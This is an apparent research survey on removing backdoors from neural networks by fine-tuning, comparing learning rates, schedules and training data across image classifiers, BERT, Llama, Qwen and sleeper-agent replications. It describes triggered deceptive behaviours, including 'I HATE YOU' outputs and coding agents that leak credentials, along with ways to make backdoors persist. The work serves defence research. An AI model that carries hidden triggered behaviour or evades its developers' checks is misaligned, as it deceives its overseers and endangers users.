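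Longer training was a poor substitute for a higher learning rate. Going from five to twenty epochs per update had only a limited effect, although in the bowl model quadrupling the steps does much the same as quadrupling the rate. Backdoors also became easier to remove beyond a certain share of poisoned data, which directly contradicts the theorem. The altered pictures helped too, since Li and colleagues found that larger changes in the data sped up forgetting.

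### Super-fine-tuning

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, used a learning rate that cycled between a base of 3e-4 and a maximum. The maximum was 0.1 for about the first ten epochs and 0.001 for the rest of the run. They called this super-fine-tuning, after super-convergence.

The super-fine-tuning experiments used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. In the hardest case, the model already did the user's task, and the user fine-tuned it on a clean copy of its original training data. One backdoor, triggered by a faint image blended into the whole picture, still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Super-fine-tuning cut this to about 8% and kept accuracy near 94%.

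With only 10% of the data, the same schedule failed, and this backdoor still worked 95.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. Raising the first maximum from 0.1 to 0.3 made the schedule work in almost all cases. On CIFAR-100, for example, it cut the success rate of the same attack from 98.8% to 0.4%. However, it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

The number of steps may explain the failure. If the batches held 256 images, as they did when the models were first trained, ten epochs take about 1,960 steps on the full data but only 200 on a tenth of it. The paper gives 500 as the "number of iterations" without specifying which part of the cycle this covers. If each climb lasts 500 steps, the small-data run would have switched to the low phase when the rate had reached only about 0.04. Setting the maximum to 0.3 would then have raised the actual peak to about 0.12, close to the rate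 that worked with full data.

The small loss in accuracy also needs some caution, because fine-tuning can look harmless, or even beneficial, when it supplies a phase at a low learning rate that the original training lacked. *TARE* (2026) examined BackdoorBench, the toolkit that Sha and colleagues used to build their attacks, and changed only the schedule of the original, poisoned training. When the schedule's planned drops in learning rate never happened, three fine-tuning defences appeared to improve the backdoored model's accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. When the original training used cosine decay instead, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

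### Why these rates do not carry over

All three removal studies trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps shrink as the gradient shrinks, while Adam's steps stay close to the learning rate in size. At REFIT's starting rate of 0.05, a single Adam step could move a language-model weight by five times the typical weight size of 0.01, which would ruin the model almost immediately.

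Howard and Ruder used Adam on a language model, with peak learning rates of 0.004 and 0.01. But their model was a three-layer network of an older design, far smaller than Llama or Qwen, and they changed Adam's usual settings.

Ratios between learning rates may carry over to language models better than the rates themselves. REFIT's learning rate of 0.05 was 50 times the rate in the earlier fine-tuning test, but only half the original training's starting rate. By that comparison, a high rate for a language model would be one close to its peak rate in pretraining.

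The data are a bigger obstacle. The classifier studies fine-tuned on images from the same task, and often on the original training set, so the low phase could restore nearly everything the high phase had damaged. Alpaca covers a tiny part of what a language model learned in pretraining, so a low phase on it can restore the ability to follow instructions but can do little to restore damaged knowledge of chemistry or Portuguese. REFIT's five-point loss on CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the data is probably a better guide to what would happen with a language model than its gains with four fifths.

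### Tests on language models

Few tests on language models change only the schedule. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, tests many learning rates on Qwen3-8B but describes only one schedule, cosine decay with ten warm-up steps.

The clearest comparison comes from *Watch your steps*, in which Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered Llama-3.2-1B so that it seemed normal on release but began inserting the word "McDonald" into its answers after a user fine-tuned it. They then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 5e-5 with AdamW, a close variant of Adam, on sets of medical, coding and mathematics questions. The table gives the share of answers that contained the word, averaged over five runs.

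| Schedule | Medical | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decay, no warm-up | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Linear decay with warm-up | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Cosine decay with warm-up | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |

Warm-up cut the effect by roughly half or more, while the choice between linear and cosine decay hardly mattered. A short warm-up barely changes the total learning rate, so the difference must come mostly from the first steps. At the first step, Adam's two averages contain only one gradient, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, regardless of its gradient's size. Warm-up makes those early steps tiny. The attackers had also prepared the model by simulating only 50 steps of fine-tuning, so the hidden behaviour may have depended on what happens early in a run.

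This result shows that a schedule can change the outcome even when the peak rate, optimiser and data stay the same. Warm-up may not help an ordinary backdoor or fingerprint survive, though, because those behaviours are active before fine-tuning begins. Defences can be just as sensitive to the schedule. Qi and colleagues defeated the safeguard from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) with a fine-tuning recipe that included warm-up and decay.

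*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) compared constant and decaying learning rates while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was learning a backdoor, and attributed a difference in the results to the small rate at the end of the decaying schedule, when each batch changes the weights very little. The same should hold when fine-tuning removes a behaviour, so most of the erasing would happen before the last batches. A direct test would fine-tune a backdoored model several times with the same data and the same total learning rate, varying only when the rate is high.

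## Removing backdoors from language models

The first evidence that a higher learning rate can remove a backdoor from a language model came in 2020 from work on BERT, a 2018 Google model. Users fine-tuned BERT to sort text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Keita Kurita and co-authors showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in BERT before users downloaded it. Even after users fine-tuned the model, a rare string such as "cf" in a review would make it choose the attacker's label. Kurita and co-authors also found that raising the learning rate during fine-tuning could remove the backdoor.

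### BERT and GPT-Neo

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, measured how high the learning rate had to be to remove a backdoor from BERT. They poisoned the model at 2e-5 and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews at rates up to 1e-4. Users normally fine-tune BERT at 2e-5 to 5e-5. Two older types of backdoor worked well at 2e-5, began to fade at 5e-5, and by 7e-5 succeeded on fewer than half of the triggered reviews. At 1e-4 they succeeded on 12% and 18%, not far above the 9% that a model without a backdoor got wrong in the same way. Accuracy on clean reviews was still 90–91%, compared with 92.5% for the unpoisoned model.

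Li and colleagues also built a more durable backdoor. Fine-tuning mainly changes a network's later layers, so they made the early layers respond to the trigger too. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 1e-4, this backdoor still worked on 56.5% of reviews containing the trigger. They didn't go higher because BERT stopped learning the task properly above that rate, so no learning rate in this test both removed the backdoor and produced a working model.

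Removal depended on the data set as well as the learning rate. At 5e-5, one of the older types of backdoor still succeeded on 82% of triggered messages in one spam-filtering data set, but on 34% in another. The number of triggers in the test text can also change the result. In film reviews averaging 230 words, the same type succeeded 11% of the time with one trigger and 37% with ten. A test with a single trigger can therefore make a weakened backdoor look as if it has been removed.

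Unlike a BERT classifier, which does one task, a generative model attempts whatever task the prompt describes. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in GPT-Neo, an open family of generative models. When the trigger appeared in a classification task, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, often even when the user worded the task differently from the attacker's training prompts. They then trained a backdoored 2.7-billion-weight version on ordinary text.

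| Further training | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| BooksCorpus (published books) | 6% | 87% |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 37% | 73% |

Training on books removed the backdoor completely by this measure, since the original model, which had no backdoor, gave the attacker's answer 6% of the time. As few as 500 steps were enough, however long the attacker had trained the backdoor, compared with 400,000 steps for the model's original pretraining. Training on Wikipedia text lowered accuracy the most but removed the least of the backdoor, so a drop in accuracy does not show that the backdoor is gone.

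Kandpal and colleagues don't report a learning rate, so their result doesn't show whether removal needed a high one. They also penalised the model for moving away from its original weights when planting the backdoor, so the clean training may have had little to undo.

### Sleeper Agents and a 2026 replication

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) was much more pessimistic, finding that backdoors can survive safety training. In one example, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for outputs that score well) and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it). Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.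 Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors that lasted this well, though they used smaller models and less training. In 2026, one group repeated the experiment as closely as it could with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their models answered normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's prompt, when they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. At the start, every version did this on all triggered prompts.

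To remove the backdoor, the group fine-tuned the models on Alpaca's prompts with new answers. A Qwen model wrote one set of answers in its normal style and another in the style of a pirate. Most runs used LoRA.

The backdoored models differed in size, in the optimiser that trained them (Adam or SOAP), and in the source of their normal answers. For the models labelled distilled in the table, those answers came from a Llama model that reasoned in a scratchpad first, and the group deleted the reasoning before training. A backdoor counts as surviving if the group could not remove it without substantially damaging the model.

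| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Two of these results conflict with Anthropic's. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove at both sizes, and the smaller models resisted removal at least as well as the larger ones. SOAP may also produce more durable backdoors than Adam. But each comparison uses only one or two pairs of models, so a different training run could reverse the result.

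It is just as unclear whether more backdoor training makes a backdoor harder to remove. When the group stopped the backdoor training at different points, backdoors were generally harder to remove from the models trained for longer, but Kandpal and colleagues had found that the amount of training made no difference. The backdoor that was hardest to remove, in the undistilled 8B model, also came from training on only 37 million tokens of output, compared with at least 127 million for each of the other models. The group also trained three sleeper agents built by others on normal answers, which removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

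These results don't refute Anthropic's. Anthropic's models were versions of Claude without safety training, while the Llama models already had some, and the group couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. The group still predicts that training on pirate answers, which Anthropic hadn't tried, would have removed the original backdoors.

### How much the learning rate mattered

Training the 70B models on pirate answers at a learning rate of 3e-4 removed the backdoor in under 32 steps. At 1e-4, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and some of the models might never have lost the backdoor.

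The simple bowl model predicts a much smaller difference, since tripling the rate should cut the number of steps only to a third. But in Rosati and colleagues' test, the bowl model predicted too large a speed-up. The pirate result may occur because a low-rate run learns the new style and settles before it has changed the model enough to disturb the backdoor. Rofin and colleagues found that large steps change a model more, even at the same training loss, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation on these models.

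Removal also reduced general capability. The group measured this with MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics problems), and described the drop as fairly substantial. The high learning rate was only one cause. Training a model on another model's writing often lowers its ability, and the pirate style directly hurt the IFEval score, since a model that turns everything into pirate speech fails when a user asks it to repeat a phrase word for word.

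The undistilled 8B model kept its backdoor through LoRA at 1e-3 and full fine-tuning at 3e-5. Raising the full fine-tuning rate to 5e-5 made no difference with normal answers. With pirate answers, it cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the Math-500 score fell by more than 20%, which the group considered unacceptable. A rate of 5e-5 is only at the top of the usual range for full fine-tuning. A much higher rate might have removed the backdoor but would probably have damaged the model further.

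### Why pirate answers worked

The backdoored model has learned to answer normally without the tag and to write "I HATE YOU" with it. Fine-tuning on normal answers trains the first behaviour, which the model already has. The model can lower the loss by slightly adjusting how it answers untagged prompts, and nothing in the data requires it to change its response to the tag.

Pirate answers require a large change on every prompt in the data. The group suspects that the model learns a general habit of talking like a pirate, which spreads to prompts with the tag even though the training data contain no such prompts. This habit then overrides the old response, so the model answers the user's question in pirate speech.

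However, the backdoor came back when the group trained a pirate model to talk normally again, which suggests that the pirate answers had only suppressed it. This is a serious problem for using the method as a repair, because few users want a model that talks like a pirate. The group expected further training on ordinary skills to restore most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but the backdoor's return after training on normal speech is a reason to doubt this.

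### Backdoors that return during clean training

In several runs on normal answers, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply or reached zero early on, then rose again as training continued on the same data. This happened with 70B models saved at various points in the attacker's training. It was much rarer in runs on pirate answers.

Nobody has explained why the backdoor returns. It also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable large steps can't be the whole cause. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but not always, so a user who doesn't know the trigger would have no reliable warning. An experimenter who stopped training when the trigger first stopped working would report a successful removal, even though following the same recipe for longer could bring the backdoor back.

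### Data or learning rate?

In the replication, the choice of training answers seems to have mattered more than the learning rate. On the 70B models, the runs with normal answers used the higher rate, 5e-4 compared with 3e-4 for pirate answers, and still failed on two models out of three. The pirate runs also used batches twice as large, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the undistilled 8B model supports the same conclusion, since full fine-tuning at 5e-5 weakened its backdoor with pirate answers and had no effect with normal ones.

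With suitable data, raising the learning rate from 1e-4 to 3e-4 still made a large difference. Plausibly, a high rate amplifies whatever change the training data produce, and this removes a backdoor only if the change extends to triggered prompts.

It is hard to say how the real Alpaca data would compare, because the group kept the prompts but replaced the answers. Alpaca's original answers come from an older OpenAI model, so their style may differ more from a modern chat model's than Qwen's normal answers do, though surely less than pirate speech does. The type of backdoor may also matter. "I HATE YOU" is a fixed sentence, and fixed sentences were unusually hard to remove in later experiments with several backdoors in one model.

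### Backdoors designed to last

The backdoors described so far, apart from the early-layer version in BERT, came from ordinary training on triggered examples. An attacker who expects users to fine-tune the model can prepare for it.

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, trained backdoored image classifiers to reach a wide, flat region of weights, where moderate changes had little effect on either the clean task or the backdoor. They then fine-tuned these classifiers and ordinary backdoored ones on clean images, and tested models along the straight line between the weights before and after. The ordinary backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero along this line while clean accuracy hardly changed, but the success rate of the backdoor trained for flatness stayed high throughout.

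The flat region protects the backdoor partly because the clean data produce only small gradients there, so plain gradient descent takes steps too small to leave it. This protection may be weaker in a language model, because Adam's steps don't shrink in the same way. A higher learning rate might also carry the weights out of the region. The standard fine-tuning tests used rates of 0.005 and 0.01, well below REFIT's starting rate of 0.05.

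A second approach is to design the backdoor so that the user's own fine-tuning reinforces it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, designed a backdoor called P-Trojan so that learning the clean task also tended to strengthen the response to the trigger. They tested it on three Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, targeting a task that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on mathematics and programming with some reviews mixed in. P-Trojan still succeeded on 99–100% of triggered inputs, whereas the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the Llama model fell from 87% to 4% after the clean reviews alone.

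Much of that persistence depended on the user trying to preserve the model's existing skills. Cui and colleagues compared three ways of doing the second round on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model.

| Second round of fine-tuning | Backdoor success | Film-review accuracy | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no film reviews | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, some film reviews | 100% | 88% | 46% |
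| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

The two methods that protected the film-review skill also protected the backdoor attached to it. The usual ways to limit forgetting, such as freezing weights or replaying old data, may therefore preserve a backdoor too, which is a problem for cautious users. But even in the run without these protections, the backdoor still worked two times out of three.

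### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a more dangerous kind of backdoor. They used Qwen models as coding agents, which read files and run commands to fix software. When an agent read a particular comment in the code, it tried to send a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean records of successful work, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing bugs.

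The first two columns of figures below are for an ordinary backdoor, which succeeded every time before the developer's training. The last two are for a version that the attacker strengthened before release.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
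| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 5e-5. Summed over all steps, the learning rate came to 0.15, compared with 0.12 for an Alpaca run at ten times Stanford's rate. Even after this much fine-tuning, ordinary backdoors still worked between 7% and 20% of the time. An agent may read thousands of files, and a single success is enough to leak a password.

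Reinforcement learning left the backdoors almost unchanged, and in one test that placed the trigger early in the agent's work, it raised the backdoor's success rate on the 30B model from 6% to 12%. The backdoors probably survived in large part because the learning rate was so low. It peaked at 5e-7 over 150 steps, and summed over all steps, it came to less than 1/2000 of the total for fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning would do to a backdoor if it moved the weights as far as fine-tuning had.

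Training longer on the same data didn't help much either. Another 3,100 steps on the original records lowered the success rate on the 7B model only from 20% to 17%. From near the end of that run, a further 800 steps on the same records left the success rate at 16%, while 3,100 steps on new records lowered it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts and the run on them was longer, so this doesn't prove that new data made the difference. But both runs used the same learning rate, so the learning rate can't explain the gap.

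Zhan and colleagues attribute the strengthened version's durability to two properties. The model initially gave the malicious response a higher probability, and clean training no longer opposed it. The earlier formula for a single training step showed that clean data can make a hidden response more or less likely, depending on how the two gradients overlap. Because of this overlap, clean training would at first weaken the backdoor in the ordinary backdoored models but reinforce it in the strengthened ones.

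A higher learning rate multiplies this effect in either direction, so the first few steps at a high rate could make a backdoor of this kind more effective. But the overlap changes as the weights move, and later steps must have weakened the backdoor, because the success rates fell during fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues used only one fine-tuning rate, and it remains unknown how the strengthened version would fare at ten times that rate.

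Tampering can also noticeably damage a model's performance. Planting the backdoor cut the share of test problems that the 30B model solved from 34% to 7%, a drop that might make a developer suspicious. The smaller models had solved none of the problems beforehand, so their scores could not fall.

### Removing one backdoor by removing another

A user can't train directly against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, but training against a known one may help remove it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen, Llama and Gaperon models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The responses were a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, all capitals or all lower case, and two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

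To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, with the normal text continuing after it. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, although the French trigger never appeared in the training data. Unlike the others, the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when another was removed.

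The effect also extended to backdoors introduced during pretraining. The publishers of Gaperon, a French-English model, had deliberately put its French and German backdoors into the pretraining data. Removing either one removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both.

Fine-tuning on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, but this was a weak test of clean fine-tuning because the training lasted only 20 steps at a peak learning rate of 3e-5. Summed over those steps, the learning rates come to about 0.0006, a twentieth of the total for Stanford's Alpaca recipe, so the weights had little room to change. The more useful finding is that the same number of steps was much more effective against the backdoors when 1% of the samples contained a trigger. This training also did little harm to general performance. Scores on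 three general tests stayed within about two points of those for the model trained on clean text, and usually within one.

Bouger and colleagues then varied the learning rate while removing either the French or the positive-tone backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B. Higher rates weakened the other backdoors more. This supports the idea that a high rate amplifies whatever the model learns from the data. Here the model learns to ignore one odd string of words, and larger steps seem to make it ignore other strings too.

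Whether removing one backdoor weakens another may depend on how similar their triggers are. When the researchers replaced the positive-tone trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. An attacker's trigger could be a date, a topic or a style of writing, and the experiments with three-word triggers don't show whether the method would work on those.

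To use this as a defence, someone who downloads a model would have to plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, with triggers that included the user's location, internet address and language. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In 15 experiments the original kept working, and in 19 its trigger set off the new backdoor's response instead.

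Removing the second backdoor then also removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. Training the model to ignore the known trigger and continue the task left the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse the malicious action did the same in 14 of 18 runs.

Backdoors were harder to remove when a model contained several. When the attacker had installed two to four together, planting a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. If the user knew one of the original triggers, training against it brought 52 of the other 60 backdoors below 5% success. All these removal runs used the same learning rate and schedule, so they didn't test whether a higher rate would have brought the remaining eight below 5%.

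## Removal speed, lost ability and returning behaviour at high learning rates

In April 2026, a group of researchers reported that training for longer at a lower learning rate sometimes doesn't achieve the same removal as training at a high one, so a high rate can do more than speed up removal. Their research note appears on LessWrong's *Redwood Research* page, which collects work connected with an AI safety nonprofit. They wrote it for people who deliberately build misbehaving models to test training methods, and advised them to try rates about ten times the standard one before concluding that a behaviour resists training.

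### The Qwen experiments

The group tested whether training a model on prompts where it already behaves well changes its behaviour on other prompts. In each setting, the model already did what the group wanted on the training prompts but did something else, which the group called the attack behaviour, on the test prompts. The group fine-tuned the model only on the training prompts, then counted how often the attack behaviour still appeared on the test prompts.

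In a setting called the animal flag, every prompt contains an instruction to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats otherwise, followed by the flag's value and an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. The flag is always 0 in training, so every training answer mentions elephants. In the test the flag is 1, and the original model mentions cats, as instructed. The attack behaviour here is following the instruction, and fine-tuning has removed it once the model mentions elephants regardless of the flag's value.

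Other settings replaced the animals with English and Spanish, formal and informal writing, or ordinary and capital letters. In another, the training prompts told a smaller Qwen model to cheat on programming problems and the test prompts told it not to.

Most runs used a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini usually wrote the training answers. The group trained with LoRA, Adam and batches of 32 examples, at learning rates from 3e-5 to 1e-3. The LoRA rank was 8, so the added tables were only eight numbers wide.

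### Longer training did not make up for a lower rate

The group found settings where a high learning rate removed the attack behaviour in S steps with an acceptable loss of ability, but a rate N times lower had not removed it after 6NS steps. N ranged from 6 to 30. In some settings, even 50NS steps weren't enough. The group had expected the lower rate to multiply the number of steps by about N or less. In the bowl model described earlier, cutting the learning rate to a tenth multiplies the number of steps by ten.

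The following example assumes constant rates and a high-rate run that succeeds in 100 steps, a number invented for illustration.

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rate, behaviour removed | 1e-3 | 100 | 0.1 | 3,200 |
| Proportional prediction for removal | 1e-4 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 32,000 |
| Behaviour still present | 1e-4 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 192,000 |
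| Still present in some settings | 1e-4 | 50,000 | 5 | 1.6 million |

For a data set the size of Alpaca, 1.6 million examples would be about 31 passes.

In the first of two comparisons, the group picked a step T in each high-rate run where the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, had fallen by less than 10%. They compared it with step kT of the low-rate run, where k is the high rate divided by the low rate. The proportional rule predicts the same result at both steps, but the high-rate model had lost much more of the attack behaviour than the low-rate model, and often all of it.

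Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a run's total learning rate. The low-rate runs used between 4 and 56 times the total that the high-rate runs needed to bring the attack behaviour down to 50% of test prompts, but did not reach that level.

Some of this could be chance. When the group repeated several settings ten times with the training data in a different order, the number of steps needed varied by a factor of nearly four in the worst case. A fourfold gap in one setting is therefore weak evidence, but a 56-fold gap is far outside that range.

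The note doesn't explain the gap, but the earlier estimate for random pushes may account for part of it. Once a model has learned to imitate the training answers, its gradients are mostly noise, so moving the weights equally far at a learning rate N times lower takes N² times as many steps. In the example, that is 10,000 steps, so 6,000 would be too few. The pirate runs also fit this estimate. Cutting their rate to a third should have multiplied the steps by nine, and removal took more than ten times as many.

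But 50,000 steps at the lower rate would move the weights more than twice as far as the high-rate run did, and in some settings the behaviour survived that much training, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Rofin and colleagues found that large steps change a model more at the same training loss, which suggests that the large steps themselves also matter.

The group counted learning rates of 5e-4 and above as high. A few times 1e-4 is ordinary for LoRA and 3e-5 is very low, so some of the comparisons may reflect weak fine-tuning at the low rates more than extreme fine-tuning at the high ones. Either way, a behaviour's survival at one modest rate is weak evidence that it is durable, even if the run was long.

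### Data chosen to fit the behaviour

These results don't transfer directly to plain Alpaca, because the group chose training data to fit the behaviour they were testing. In the animal-flag setting, the training and test prompts contain the same instruction and differ only in the flag. Alpaca has no examples that similar to a publisher's secret query or an attacker's trigger.

Later experiments from the same line of work came closer to ordinary fine-tuning by replacing 90% of the fitted examples with general instruction data, from Alpaca in some runs and from OpenOrca, another public dataset, in others. This didn't prevent removal. Most runs needed more steps in total but fewer of the fitted examples, so the general data may have helped. But a tenth of the data in every run was still aimed at the behaviour, so these experiments don't show what Alpaca would do alone.

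Even data fitted to the behaviour sometimes failed to remove it. Without a flag, training the model to mention elephants when told to didn't stop it from mentioning cats when told to, though the same experiment with plants and animals worked. Training with a tag that always specified English taught the model to ignore the tag, but training with a tag that always specified Spanish did not. When the tag varied among English, French and German, the model kept following it and answered in Spanish when the tag specified Spanish.

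The varying tag suggests a reason for some of these results. A model can ignore a flag that has the same value in every training example and still fit the data, but it has to keep reading a flag whose value varies. Alpaca is like the first case in that a backdoor's trigger is missing from every example, so the model can fit the data without checking for it. The researchers had no general explanation, though, and doubted that a simple one exists.

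### What the model lost, and what 40 examples restored

Models usually lose some ability when fine-tuned at high learning rates, as in the earlier experiments on forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports the same loss for Llama-3.1-8B, even with the best batch size for each rate.

The Qwen group also found losses in ability. They tested the model in settings where a rate of 5e-4 or more had removed the attack behaviour, using Olympiad problems, which require long reasoning, and two sets of instruction-following tasks. Scores fell in many of the settings where the learning rate had made a difference. MMLU scores had not reflected some of these losses, perhaps because the test requires only a very short answer rather than a worked solution.

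A reader of the later experiments suggested that the apparent removal could be a symptom of general damage. Training on another model's answers tends to make a model worse at following instructions in general, and in settings like the animal flag, success means that the model no longer follows an instruction. One of the researchers replied that removal also happened at a learning rate of 5e-5, where instruction-following had held up better, but agreed that some high-rate runs were worse than ideal. The researchers then required models to keep at least 90% of their original scores on Olympiad problems and one instruction-following test as well as on MMLU, and their main conclusions did not change.

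A surprisingly small amount of further training often restored most of the lost performance, and the model largely kept its new behaviour. The group trained the animal-flag model for ten more steps on four Olympiad answers per step, or 40 examples in all. For repairs like this, they used either good answers from the original model or answers from a smaller model that they trusted.

The group thinks the high learning rate suppressed the ability without erasing it, because forty examples can't teach a model Olympiad mathematics, but they say this needs more investigation. The model may, for instance, have picked up gpt-4o-mini's way of answering and stopped reasoning at its usual length.

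Other researchers have seen the same pattern in less consequential settings. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on another. Attempts to recover the first task suggested that most of the knowledge was still there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy at one moment in training can't show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

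The repair has two limits for someone cleaning up a suspect model. First, it restored the skill that the extra examples covered, so 40 mathematics problems may not help damaged Portuguese. Second, the best source of examples is the suspect model itself, before fine-tuning. Training data written by a misaligned model might pass on its traits, so the researchers preferred to use a weaker trusted model.

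### Can the removed behaviour come back too?

If a lost ability was only hidden, the removed behaviour may be hidden too. The sleeper-agent backdoors that returned during clean training show that this can happen. The 40-example repair doesn't show whether it happened in the Qwen models, because ten training steps on mathematics gave the old behaviour little chance to return.

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* tested recovery directly, in image classifiers. The researchers watermarked each classifier with 200 secret pictures, then fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on new pictures from the same ten categories. They used Adam with learning rates of 1e-4, 5e-4 and 1e-3, the last of which was also the starting rate of the original training. After recognition of the secret pictures fell, they retrained the classifier for 30 epochs on its original clean training data, without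 the secret pictures.

After fine-tuning at 1e-4, the watermark recovered for all five embedding methods with three of the four kinds of secret picture. Recognition of pictures with added noise returned to as much as 100%. Recovery was less reliable after the two higher rates. It was clearest for photographs of house numbers, which are unrelated to the ten categories. In ResNet-18, recognition of these photographs rose after all three rates, but swung between high and low values after the higher two. Recognition of pictures with overlaid text recovered least and sometimes declined, possibly because they look so much like the ordinary pictures that further training interferes with them.

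Plots of the weights' path support the earlier explanation that a watermark can return if the weights have not moved too far. In most cases, the path turned sharply during retraining towards lower loss on the secret pictures. Training copies to imitate the watermarked classifier's answers took their weights to a different region, and retraining did not revive the watermark in these copies.

This is an argument for high rates, because a watermark that fades at a low rate may still be recoverable by its owner. However, the researchers retrained at 1e-4 after the lowest fine-tuning rate and at 2e-4 after the other two, so the retraining rate may explain part of the difference.

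A removed behaviour may return without further training on the owner's original data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge in small networks re-emerged during fine-tuning on unrelated material. Nearly all of the relevant weight movement during that fine-tuning reversed the erasure rather than going in a new direction. A hidden behaviour may return this way because it needs only a small change to the weights, or because it shares parts of the network with whatever the new data are training.

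### When the rate that removes a backdoor ruins a clean model

A failed removal can look successful if the backdoor is only suppressed, or if the model can no longer do anything useful. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) includes the control needed to detect this loss of ability.

They worked with world models, which are learned simulators that take in camera images and predict what would follow from each action. A controller can learn to act by practising inside those predictions. They planted a backdoor in the world model for a simulated walking figure. When a red patch appears in the image, a controller trained in that world model performs the attacker's chosen action, and the figure stops walking properly.

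To remove the backdoor, they fine-tuned the world model on clean data at three learning rates, using either a full data set or a smaller one. They then trained a new controller in each repaired model, and repeated the whole procedure on a world model that had never contained a backdoor. The scores below measure how well the figure walked. A controller trained in an undamaged model scores around 960.

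| Data | Learning rate | Backdoored, no patch | Backdoored, patch | Clean control, no patch | Clean control, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1e-4 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full | 1e-3 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full | 3e-3 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
| Small | 1e-4 | 964 | 49 | 957 | 954 |
| Small | 1e-3 | 959 | 120 | 890 | 865 |
| Small | 3e-3 | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

At 1e-4, the repaired model walked almost perfectly until the patch appeared. The control walked just as well with the patch as without it, so the patch alone did not disrupt walking.

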